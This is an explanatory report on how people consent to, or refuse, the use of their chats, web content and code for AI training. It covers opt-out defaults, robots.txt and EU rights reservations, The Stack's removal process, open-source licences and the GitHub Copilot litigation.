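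Refusing is usually easy. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* describes opting out of GitHub's program, which takes a few clicks, as "fairly straightforward". But refusing can also mean losing features. At Google, someone who turns off Keep Activity also loses Gemini's connections to Gmail, Google Docs, Maps, Photos and several other services. Some of these features may need stored activity, but Google's help page doesn't explain why a user can't keep the connection to Gmail and refuse only the training. Users can partly get around this with temporary chats, which Google doesn't train on.

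OpenAI has a separate setting for training on full Codex environments, and opting out in ChatGPT or through the company's privacy portal doesn't change it. Grok users who aren't logged in can't opt out in some regions outside the EU and the UK.

Feedback is another exception. If a ChatGPT user has opted out and then clicks "thumbs down" on one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user gives Google feedback, Google also collects the user's last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files. Clicking the button is an active step, but most people would do it to say that the answer was bad, not to consent to training.

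GitHub also argues that its approach "aligns with established industry practices", and heise reports that GitHub pointed to Microsoft, Anthropic and the software company JetBrains. Users may come to expect a practice if it is common enough. But Anthropic had changed its default only months earlier, and Microsoft owns GitHub. A common practice also leaves users with less choice, because those who dislike the terms can't easily find a competitor with better ones.

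### How much a default decides

Experiments outside AI suggest that default settings strongly affect how many people appear to agree. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be notified, about 48% agreed. When they had to tick a box to avoid being notified, about 96% were counted as agreeing. So roughly half of the people counted as agreeing by default would not have opted in. The two boxes were also worded differently, but in a second experiment the default had an effect independent of the wording.

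Silence can be just as misleading under an opt-in scheme. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate (opt-in), 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate (opt-out). When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, which is much closer to the opt-out result.

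AI companies could therefore argue that many silent users would agree if asked. But organ donation has much more moral appeal than improving a commercial product, so the 79% doesn't show how those users would answer. A company could find out by showing new users two equally prominent buttons, with neither selected in advance. Anthropic's pop-up already required an answer, so it would only have needed a switch with no default setting.

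Screen design also affects whether people consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) tested cookie notices on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20. The sample was small, and people may care less about cookies than about their conversations. Still, the drop in consent with more detailed choices suggests why a company might hesitate to give users a separate switch for every repository.

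GitHub's AI training setting had confusing wording, according to a blog post by the cloud company Tenki. Disabling it only opts the user out of training, but the label for "Disabled" read "You won't have access to the feature", which sounds as if Copilot would stop working. The label may have been an oversight, since a settings page could use the same text for every feature, but it may have led some users who wanted to opt out to leave the setting on.

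*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, found further gaps in what users can learn. It used categories from California's privacy law to compare the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the companies appeared to keep chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. These findings are tentative because the policies often lacked the information the researchers needed, and the study couldn't show what the companies actually did with the data. But if specialists couldn't determine a company's practices from its policies, ordinary users can't have known what they were accepting. King and colleagues recommend that developers ask users to opt in.

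### Changing the terms later

A company may change its terms after a user has agreed to them. In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned AI companies that they could be acting unfairly or deceptively if they loosened their data practices and told consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms. One precedent was its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected.

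The warning was a blog post, so it created no new rule, and the agency would still have to prove each case. It also covers a fairly narrow kind of conduct. Neither Anthropic's change nor GitHub's looks much like Gateway Learning's. Anthropic announced its change and applied it only to new and resumed chats, and GitHub gave notice and reversed its default for future use.

In December 2025, Microsoft told users in its Copilot FAQ that it didn't train its Copilot models on uploaded files, whatever their privacy settings. By May 2026, the same FAQ listed "the images or files you upload" among the data Microsoft used for training. The opt-out, which had covered "past, present, and future conversations" in December, now covered only future ones.

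Microsoft says it removes names, addresses and other identifying details before training, and users can still refuse. But it keeps uploaded files for up to 18 months, so it could still have a file that someone uploaded in December, relying on the earlier promise. The May version sets no cut-off date to exclude such files. The two versions don't show whether Microsoft notified users in some other way or has trained on any older uploads.

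Microsoft has also expanded its program geographically. Its *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* excluded the European Economic Area "until further notice", but the FAQ no longer lists the area as an exclusion.

An unclear change at LinkedIn, which Microsoft also owns, made users suspicious. In September 2024 they found a setting called "Data for Generative AI Improvement" that was already turned on. The news site 404 Media reported that LinkedIn had begun using members' data before it updated its privacy policy. In January 2025 a customer sued on behalf of people who paid for LinkedIn Premium, alleging that the company had disclosed their private messages to others for AI training.

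LinkedIn denied this, and the plaintiff withdrew the suit nine days after filing it. His lawyer said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it hadn't used private messages for training, though he still blamed its late disclosures for the confusion. Outsiders haven't seen that evidence, but the lawyer's statement is fairly strong support for the denial because he had every reason to look for evidence against it. The complaint had tried to infer what LinkedIn did with its data from changes in its policy, which can only show what a company permits itself to do.

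### Consenting for other people

Even a fully informed user can't consent to training on data that belongs to someone else. This problem arises most often at work, where either the employer or the employee may make the decision.

In May 2024 users of Slack noticed that its privacy principles allowed it to analyze messages and files to develop machine-learning models. Individual employees couldn't opt out. The owner of the workspace had to email Slack and ask it to exclude the whole organization. Slack replied that it used the models for tasks such as recommending channels and emoji and ranking search results, that they couldn't reproduce customers' messages, and that it didn't train generative models on customer data. It then rewrote the principles to make this clearer.

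If Slack's description was accurate, the risk of someone's message reappearing elsewhere was low, and many of the angriest posts were wrong about the kind of model involved. The complaint about consent was stronger. A workspace owner may have authority over a company's business records, but employees also use Slack to tell a manager about an illness or complain to a friend. Those employees had no say and depended on an administrator who might never have read the policy.

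In 2023, Samsung employees decided for the company what data to share with ChatGPT. Korean media reported that workers in its semiconductor division entered confidential material into the chatbot three times within about three weeks of getting permission to use it. Two pasted in source code to be fixed or improved, and another submitted a meeting record to turn into minutes. Samsung banned such tools on company devices that May, partly because it couldn't easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers.

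Samsung had good reason to worry, because OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations by default at the time. The reports established only that employees sent Samsung's secrets to ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that a model trained on the code or reproduced it, though people often cite the case as proof that ChatGPT leaked the secrets. The employees had no authority to license Samsung's code to OpenAI, whatever they accepted when they opened their accounts.

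Some organizations now try to settle this in advance. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned off training and gotten written approval. GitHub's exemption for enterprise-owned repositories also helps, because it depends on who owns the code as well as on the programmer's plan, but it doesn't protect a client whose freelancer keeps the code in her own account.

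The contractors whom OpenAI asked for real files from past jobs face a similar difficulty and have an added incentive to share them. They can remove names and obvious secrets, but an employee who wrote a report usually doesn't own it, and a confidentiality agreement may still apply years after she left. The former employer could give permission but doesn't know that anyone has asked. A contractor's assurance that she has the right to share a file may help OpenAI in a dispute, but it doesn't give her that right.

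Private correspondence is the hardest case, because no contract or administrator covers it. Suppose a woman emails her brother about her divorce, and he asks Gemini to summarize the message. Google acknowledges in its notice that it processes personal data about other people to answer such a request. If the brother has left Keep Activity on, Google may use the summary for training. If he has turned it off, Gemini can't connect to his Gmail, but he can still paste her message into the chat. If he then sends feedback on the summary, Google may use the chat, including her message.

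Meta has a similar exception. It says it doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so any one member of a group can decide for everyone else. Google asks users to respect others' rights and to upload only content they have permission to use, but almost nobody asks a relative for permission before having AI summarize an email from them.

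Some processing of people's messages without their consent is unavoidable. People have always shown letters to friends or lawyers without asking the sender, and an email assistant would be almost useless if it needed everyone's agreement. That justifies processing the sister's message to write the summary, but not training on it, which the brother doesn't need and his sister would probably never expect. Companies could process messages from other people without training on them, as they already do for business customers. The sister has no setting to change, and she may not know that her brother uses Gemini.

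## Refusals addressed to crawlers and dataset builders

When an AI company collects someone's blog, photographs or code from the open web, that person has no setting to change because they have no account with the company. They can leave instructions for crawlers beforehand, or ask whoever built a dataset to remove their work afterwards.

### How robots.txt works

Most instructions to crawlers are in a plain text file called robots.txt, which a website publishes at the top level of its address. A crawler that follows the convention reads this file before it collects any pages. A short one might look like this:

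```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two lines tell GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay out of the whole site. The next two let in OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for OpenAI's search results. The last two tell every other crawler to stay out of the drafts folder.

This file contains an easy mistake that lets OAI-SearchBot collect the drafts. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a crawler follows the group of lines that best matches its name, and ignores the general group (marked with an asterisk) if it finds one of its own. To keep OAI-SearchBot out of the drafts, the owner has to repeat the "Disallow: /drafts/" line in that crawler's group.

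RFC 9309, the standard for robots.txt files, also covers errors. If a site answers a request for the file with "not found" or "forbidden", a crawler may assume there are no restrictions. If the server fails, the crawler should not crawl the site at all.

According to the standard, the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a program that ignores them can still download the pages.

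### Whose refusal it is

Only someone who controls a website can write its robots.txt, so the file is a poor guide to what the owners of the content want, as Longpre and colleagues (2024) noted in *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of 14,000 web domains that had supplied AI training corpora. A novelist can close her own site to crawlers, but if a fan copies a chapter onto a forum, the forum's file applies to that copy. A photographer who sells through an agency depends on the agency's file, and a programmer who hosts code on GitHub can't edit GitHub's file.

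Many site owners don't write the file either. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 and compared their refusals with the standard files that hosting companies and shop-building platforms supply. These companies' defaults accounted for 78% of the refusals on Czech sites and 71% on Slovak ones, but 15% to 20% in the other three countries. When a company refused AI training by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites carried the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

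These platforms treat customers who haven't stated a preference as refusing AI training, so the owner of a small Czech shop may be counted as refusing without ever having thought about it. AI companies make a similar assumption when they treat users who haven't objected as having given permission.

### Newer signals

The large AI companies now use separate crawler names for separate purposes. Anthropic has ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for pages that a user asks Claude to open. A site can therefore appear in AI search results and still refuse training. Google's version, Google-Extended, has no separate crawler, so Googlebot still collects the page and the site owner relies on Google not to use it for certain AI purposes.

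Site owners can refuse by name only the crawlers they have heard of, and it is easy to leave out an important one. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Common Crawl, whose crawler is called CCBot. If a site blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, OpenAI can still get its pages from Common Crawl. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that refused particular crawlers, the share that also refused CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

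Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, avoid this problem by letting a site refuse a particular use of its content. The line "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" in robots.txt applies to any company that wants to train AI on the site. This line accounts for 81% of Czech refusals and 75% of Slovak ones, largely because of platform defaults.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a common vocabulary for such preferences. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* listed August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but that month's draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. After an earlier attempt to reach agreement failed, the group's chairs cut the most disputed terms. A companion draft on how to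 attach preferences to web content had expired by July. Even a finished standard would only provide a way to express requests, because the group has ruled out building technical enforcement.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is designed for European copyright law. "TDM" stands for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. A publisher can put the signal in a file on the website, in an individual page or in a document's metadata. Metadata is useful to authors because the refusal can stay with copies of the document until someone strips it out. Hardly anyone uses the protocol. Common Crawl found its main header in 115 of 19.7 million records in 2023, and Lawenda found a TDMRep file with a refusal on between 1 and 173 domains per country.

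Cloudflare can also block crawlers, because many websites' traffic passes through its network. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. That month it also began a trial of Pay Per Crawl, in which it quotes a crawler a price for a page and supplies the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Both measures require Cloudflare to recognize the crawler, which is harder if the crawler is disguised as an ordinary browser.

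| Signal | Who can set it | What it covers | Does it bind? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler names in robots.txt | Site operator or platform | Named crawlers, on all or part of a site | A request, though it may reserve rights in the EU | Established standard |
| Content Signals | Site operator or platform | Training, AI answers or search | As above | In use, often by default |
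| IETF AI preferences | Site operator, under the current plans | Categories of AI use | A request | Draft without consensus |
| TDMRep | Site operator, or the publisher of a file | Mining of a site, page or file | A request, designed to reserve rights in the EU | Available but rare |
| Cloudflare blocking | Site operator who uses Cloudflare | Crawlers that Cloudflare recognizes | Technically refuses the page | In use |

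### How many sites refuse

The share of sites that restrict AI crawlers depends heavily on which sites researchers count. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules for AI crawlers on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains in those corpora.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites completely blocked GPTBot, 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot and 8.9% blocked Google-Extended. Refusal rates on Lawenda's much broader lists ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Mehri and colleagues found that 18 of 569 start-ups' websites (3.2%) blocked a training crawler in October 2026. Fifteen of those 18 blocked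 no AI search crawlers, as one would expect from young companies that want customers to find them.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined about 11.6 million image samples from the 50 web domains that supplied the most to part of CommonPool, the image dataset described earlier. About 47% of the samples came from addresses whose robots.txt files now block GPTBot entirely, and 27% from addresses that block CCBot. Almost none came from addresses that block every crawler named in their files. The people who run these sites seem to object to AI crawlers in particular, but their objections came too late for CommonPool, because OpenAI announced GPTBot only in 2023, after Common Crawl had saved the dataset's last pages.

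Refusals also affect what remains available for training. Lawenda cites *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), which found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys every refusal may therefore end up with a worse selection of news unless it pays the reputable publishers for access.

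Studies that start from Common Crawl's list of websites undercount refusals, because sites that block its crawler are missing from the list. Lawenda took a random sample of 10,000 domains from Slovakia's official registry and found that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of the country's refusals.

### Which crawlers comply

Kim and colleagues tested whether bots obey robots.txt by putting different versions of the file on their own servers and recording what visiting bots did (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). Bots obeyed less often as the rules became stricter, from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Crawlers for search-engine optimization complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. The AI bots' high compliance surprised the researchers because the press had reported that AI companies were ignoring the file.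 But individual bots varied widely, and some had low compliance even though their operators had publicly promised to obey the file.

For the total ban, the researchers scored each bot by dividing its requests for robots.txt by all its requests. A perfectly obedient bot requests only that file and scores 1. Because the score is a proportion, a bot can take more forbidden pages than another and still score higher. A bot that requests the file 90 times and takes 10 forbidden pages scores 0.9, while one that requests it once and takes one forbidden page scores 0.5.

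The test also identified bots by their self-reported names. Anyone can write a scraper that uses the name GPTBot, which can make a company look worse than it is. Scrapers posing as a person's browser aren't counted as AI crawlers, so the results can also make the industry look better than it is. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues summarize two earlier studies. One found only moderate compliance by AI bots, partly because of such impersonation, while the other found that the major AI crawlers generally follow the file.

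The evidence therefore supports some trust that well-known crawlers honor refusals when they crawl under their own names. It is little help in judging companies that buy data from anonymous scrapers. A later section covers lawsuits over ignored signals.

### Reserving rights under European law

In the EU, a refusal can be legally binding even if nothing technically enforces it. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, commercial or not. This exception applies only if the rightsholder has not "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online (quoted by the web standards body W3C, 2025). Reserving the use in this way is called a rights reservation. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these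 reservations.

It is unclear whether platform defaults satisfy this rule. An AI company could argue that a shop owner who never saw the setting has not expressly reserved any rights. The platform could answer that it acts for its customers, who are free to change the file.

Article 3 of the directive has a separate exception for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out of it. Both exceptions came up when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German non-profit behind the LAION-5B image dataset. The published dataset contains only links, but LAION had downloaded one of his photos while building it. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that the photo was on a stock agency's website that prohibited automated downloading. The prohibition was written in ordinary language, so the court had to consider whether it was "machine-readable".

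Kneschke lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024 because LAION qualified for the research exception. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the judges nevertheless leaned toward accepting the agency's prohibition as a valid reservation. On December 10, 2025, the appeal court held instead that a reservation in natural language did not meet the machine-readability standard in 2021, when LAION used the photo, so the general exception in Article 4 also covered LAION. In July 2026 the case was pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

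The appeal judgment leaves open whether the same sentence would count today. Current language models can easily interpret a page of legal terms, which a program in 2021 would have struggled to do. But reading every site's terms would still take a crawler much more computation than checking one file.

Courts elsewhere in Europe have also differed, though in cases that were not about AI training. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* describes a Dutch ruling from late 2024 that a reservation need not follow any single technical standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process it in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted that a ban on a website's publicly accessible policy page could be enough.

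This dispute affects relatively few websites. Lawenda estimates that counting refusals found only in terms pages would add about 5% to the total in Germany, and 12% at most. But a single stock agency can hold millions of photographs, so the effect on the amount of protected material could be much greater.

The research exception may be the more important part of the case for rightsholders. Both courts accepted that it covered LAION, so Kneschke would have lost even with a correctly written robots.txt. The first court also held, according to the English text in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*, that publishing a free dataset is non-commercial even if other people use it commercially. A photographer therefore can't use a reservation of rights to keep her work out of LAION's dataset, though a company that makes its own copies from the dataset's links still needs a legal basis.

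### What the EU code of practice asks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign it make two commitments on rights reservations (Open Future, 2026). They must use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and they must comply with other suitable machine-readable signals that come from a standards body or a broadly agreed EU process.

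The robots.txt commitment is clear, but the other commitment depends on which opt-out signals qualify. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists several competing opt-out systems, some for whole websites and others for individual media files. The European Commission consulted on an official list of opt-out protocols until January 23, 2026. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission intended to review the list at least every two years after publishing it.

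Until rightsholders know which signals are on such a list, robots.txt is the safest choice for anyone who controls a website, but it does the least for authors whose work appears on other people's sites. A signal inside the work would suit those authors better, but developers would have to look for it in every file they collect.

### Asking The Stack to remove code

Programmers on GitHub can't set a robots.txt for their own projects, so they have to send their refusals to others, such as dataset builders. BigCode built a removal process for The Stack, the code dataset it used to train its StarCoder models.

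A developer enters her GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of her repositories are in the dataset. The tool then prepares a removal request, which she files from her GitHub account. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that BigCode accepts the request if the account name matches the repository owner's. This check is quick and requires no identity documents, but it prevents people from removing code they wrote in someone else's repository.

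In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, a free operating system, ran into this limit. In the forum discussion *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, the contributor asked someone with enough authority to file an opt-out request for the organization. Other contributors wanted the code to stay in the dataset so that models trained on it would be better at helping NixOS users. The request had to go to the project's steering committee because removing the repositories would affect everyone who had worked on them.

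When BigCode accepts a request to remove code, it leaves the code out of the next version of The Stack and keeps a record so that the code doesn't return. It can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, so it requires everyone who downloads the dataset to agree to switch to the newest permitted version. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode has no practical way to check whether they all switched. A new version also doesn't change models already trained on an older one.

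BigCode's *Datasets* page describes a plan to update The Stack every three months, depending on the number of removal requests, but Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* shows a much longer gap. Version 1.2 removed code for people who had asked by February 9, 2023, and the next version in that series, 1.3, covered requests made before July 29, 2026. The Stack v2 came out in between and applied newer requests, but someone who asked in March 2023 could still have had code in the available copy of version 1.2 three years later.

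### How many people asked

Ben Allal and colleagues report in *SantaCoder* (2023) that nine people had asked to opt out by the first cut-off in October 2022. They owned 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset. By the time BigCode prepared the training data for StarCoder in 2023, 44 people had opted out. For StarCoder 2, Lozhkov and colleagues report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) that they removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organizations.

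A later commenter in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on the AI platform Hugging Face, counted more than 1,700 requests and complained that even the earliest seemed unprocessed. The version 1.3 update may have dealt with many of them.

These numbers are tiny compared with the 137 million public repositories BigCode used to build the first version. But developers had to know the dataset existed before they could object, so the numbers don't show how many would refuse if asked. BigCode also interviewed or held workshops with 50 people, mostly from research and software. None of those interviewed wanted to opt out, and most felt neutral or positive about the use of their openly licensed code. Their answers are better evidence of approval than silence is, although people who attend workshops on data governance are not typical programmers.

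### Forks and older versions

Removing a repository doesn't remove its copies. Open-source licenses usually allow anyone to copy a project, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to remove all of the code when its owner opts out. The removal process treats a copy under another account as belonging to that account's owner.

The Stack v3, which Hugging Face released in July 2026, reduces the problem in its training version. Hugging Face collected forks only if they had at least five stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and the training version keeps one file from each group of near-identical files. But if the original disappears before the builders choose which file to keep, a copy from someone else's repository could take its place. Hugging Face also offers the full corpus, with material from 224 million repositories, which keeps all the near-duplicates and leaves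 personal details and keys unredacted.

Removed code can also remain available in old releases. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer called arborelia complained that the lookup tool showed her code as removed from version 2.1, while Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 with the code in it. She also objected that StarCoder 2 had been trained on the older version. Only requests made by BigCode's deadline of November 20, 2023 could affect that model. The continued distribution is harder to defend, because it lets new users obtain code that the project has agreed to remove.

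### Software Heritage's conditions

The code in The Stack v2 came from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that preserves the world's public source code. By default, GitHub includes public repositories in its archiving partnership with Software Heritage and others, and an owner's opt-out applies only to future archives.

In October 2023 Software Heritage set conditions for training models on its collection of code. Developers must release the resulting models under an open license and identify exactly which files they used. Where possible, they should also let authors exclude their code before training begins. These conditions are stricter than The Stack's removal process. BigCode let programmers remove their code from the dataset but did not require other companies to publish the models they trained on it. Software Heritage wanted the public to benefit in return, but its conditions still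 allow training on code unless the author objects.

The files in The Stack v3 came directly from GitHub, with Software Heritage used only to help compile the list of repositories. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that the dataset's license permits commercial use with credit, provided users also respect the licenses of the original projects. A company can therefore train a closed model on this version without accepting the conditions Software Heritage attaches to files obtained from it.

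### Would opt-in datasets work?

*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 32 people familiar with code models, including six who had opted out of The Stack. Three of those six brought up opt-in consent, which would limit a dataset to code from volunteers, when defining ethical code generation. The sample is far too small to represent programmers in general, but it suggests that being able to opt out hadn't satisfied some of the people who did so.

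*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) gives two further reasons to prefer opt-in. Copyright normally requires permission before someone copies a work, and an owner can't send a refusal to every AI system, including those she has never heard of. Under opt-in, the developer would have to find people and ask them, and it knows what data it wants.

The main objection to asking for individual consent is the effort it would take. Xu and colleagues call it impractical for datasets of this size, and many of the 173 million repositories in the training version of The Stack v3 must belong to people who no longer read their messages. In the Hugging Face discussion, the company's head, Clément Delangue, defended opt-outs as a practical middle ground, arguing that other companies train on the same code secretly. A critic replied that this was a false choice, because Hugging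 Face could have asked permission.

How much model performance would suffer if training required consent would depend partly on how many people agreed. The training version of The Stack v3 holds about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with about 200 billion in the first version. If volunteers' repositories were of average size, about 4% of the repositories in v3 would supply as many tokens as the first StarCoder models had available. A model trained on that much code would probably fall well short of current ones, and volunteers might supply too little code in rare programming languages. Most respondents in the survey would accept a loss of accuracy of no more than 10%.

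Opt-in also wouldn't settle who can consent on behalf of a project with hundreds of contributors. But asking for consent could take much less work than contacting people one by one. GitHub already lets owners choose a license when they create a repository, and it could ask about AI training on the same page. Dataset builders could then read the answer automatically. This would do little for older projects whose owners have left, and dataset builders would have to decide whether to exclude them.

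## Open-source licences and copyright claims over training on code

A programmer (or her employer) normally holds copyright in code from the moment she writes it. Other people may not copy or adapt it without permission unless the law makes an exception. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance. Most of the licences on GitHub's licence menu set conditions for anyone who copies the code, though the menu has no question about AI training.

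### What the licenses permit

GitHub's license menu offered thirteen licenses when the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2023), an early ruling in the main lawsuit over training on code. Two waive the owner's rights. The other eleven let people copy and change the code, but require every copy or derivative work (a new work based on the old one) to name the owner and include the copyright notice and the license text. Some also have a share-alike condition, known to programmers as copyleft, which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to license it on the same terms.

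| Status of the code | What others may do | What they must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive license (MIT, BSD, Apache) | Copy, change and sell it, even inside a closed product | Keep the notices and license text |
| Share-alike license (GPL) | Copy, change and sell it | Keep the notices, and release the source code of any version they pass on under the GPL |
| Network share-alike license (AGPL) | As for the GPL | As for the GPL, and offer the source code of a modified version to people who use it over a network |
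| Public on GitHub with no license | View it and copy it within GitHub | They need permission for most other uses |
| Private | Nothing without the owner's permission | Whatever the owner asks |

Publishing code therefore doesn't give everyone unconditional permission to use it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 dispute over free software for model railroads, a US appeals court held that someone who ignores an open-source license's conditions may be infringing copyright, which is more serious than breaking a contract. Credit also has practical value to people who give their code away. The programmers in the GitHub case argued that without it they were less likely to find work.

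### Does training need the license?

One side argues that open-source licence conditions apply to training, because a developer has to copy code to train on it. The developer downloads the files, filters them and stores them in a dataset, and copyright law reserves copying to the owner. If the developer relies on the licence for permission, it must also accept the conditions. On this view, a company that sells a tool able to output someone's function without her name has used the licence without meeting its conditions.

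The argument that AI companies breach open-source licences is stronger against a model's output than against training. Open-source licences generally don't restrict how people use the code, as the law firm Skadden (2023) points out. Their conditions mostly apply when someone passes on a copy or a derivative work. Version 3 of the GPL lets people make and run copies "without conditions" if they don't pass them on. A company could therefore comply with the licence throughout training and breach it only when the model outputs the code to a customer.

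AI companies argue that training on code needs no licence because it is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The companies say that using code to train a model that writes new programs is a "transformative" purpose. They add that copyright protects code less strongly than a novel because code is functional, and that people don't subscribe to a coding assistant to get a library they could download for free. If a court accepts this, the licence conditions don't apply to training, because a licence only governs acts that need permission. The GPL acknowledges users' fair-use rights.

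Two older software cases help AI companies. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court allowed Accolade, a game maker, to copy Sega's programs to learn how to make compatible games. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy about 11,500 lines of Java into its Android system. Programmers with claims over AI training can argue that their cases are different, because neither Accolade nor Google sold a tool that could output other people's working code. Accolade studied Sega's code but wrote its own games, and Google copied only the lines that let programmers call functions by names they already knew.

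### The lawsuit over Copilot

Two anonymous developers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over Copilot and Codex (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI*). Codex was then the model behind Copilot, not OpenAI's present coding agent. Others joined the suit, and the combined complaint made twelve claims, including breach of license, fraud and misuse of personal data. It didn't include an ordinary claim of copyright infringement, possibly because that would have led straight to a dispute over fair use.

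The most important claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which protects copyright management information, including a work's title, author, copyright notice and license terms. The section forbids people to remove this information intentionally, or to distribute copies knowing that it has been removed, if they know or have reason to know that doing so will help or conceal infringement.

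To show that the removal was intentional, the programmers cited GitHub's own account of how Copilot used to behave. When a user opened an empty file, Copilot sometimes suggested the text of the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. GitHub then changed Copilot to make suggestions only when the file already had some content. The programmers alleged that Copilot's makers had designed it to leave out notices, as it now did.

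In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar let this claim continue. GitHub had argued that Copilot only failed to include the notices and never removed them, but he saw no meaningful difference. He dismissed the privacy claims because the programmers hadn't identified any personal information that Copilot had exposed, but he allowed them to try again.

He also considered standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered an injury or face a real risk of one. The complaint's examples of copied code all came from other people, so none of the plaintiffs could yet seek damages. They could still seek an order against future copying, because the companies had trained on all public GitHub repositories and, according to the complaint, GitHub's research found that Copilot reproduced training code "about 1% of the time". That figure covers everyone's code, so the chance that any one suggestion copies a particular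 plaintiff's code must be far smaller. The plaintiffs argued that people use Copilot so often that it would eventually copy code from each of them.

The plaintiffs then tested Copilot on their own code. According to the Northern District of California's (2024) summary of the amended complaint, one of Doe 5's files contained a series of software tests. When a user typed in the first test and the name of the second, Copilot offered to complete the second with an exact copy of his code. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains in its summary of the ruling that Does 1, 2 and 5 could now seek damages, while Does 3 and 4, who had found no copies, could seek only an injunction. The plaintiffs were in effect testing for discoverable memorisation. Their tests show that Copilot could reproduce the code, but not how often it would do so for someone who didn't already have part of the file.

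In June 2024 Judge Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot's output was identical to their work. Their lawyers at the Joseph Saveri Law Firm (2024) asked to appeal before the rest of the case was over, arguing that courts disagreed about whether the law requires an identical copy.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the programmers on September 16, 2026. Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel, which agreed that the programmers had standing because there was a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. But the panel held that such copying would not violate section 1202(b).

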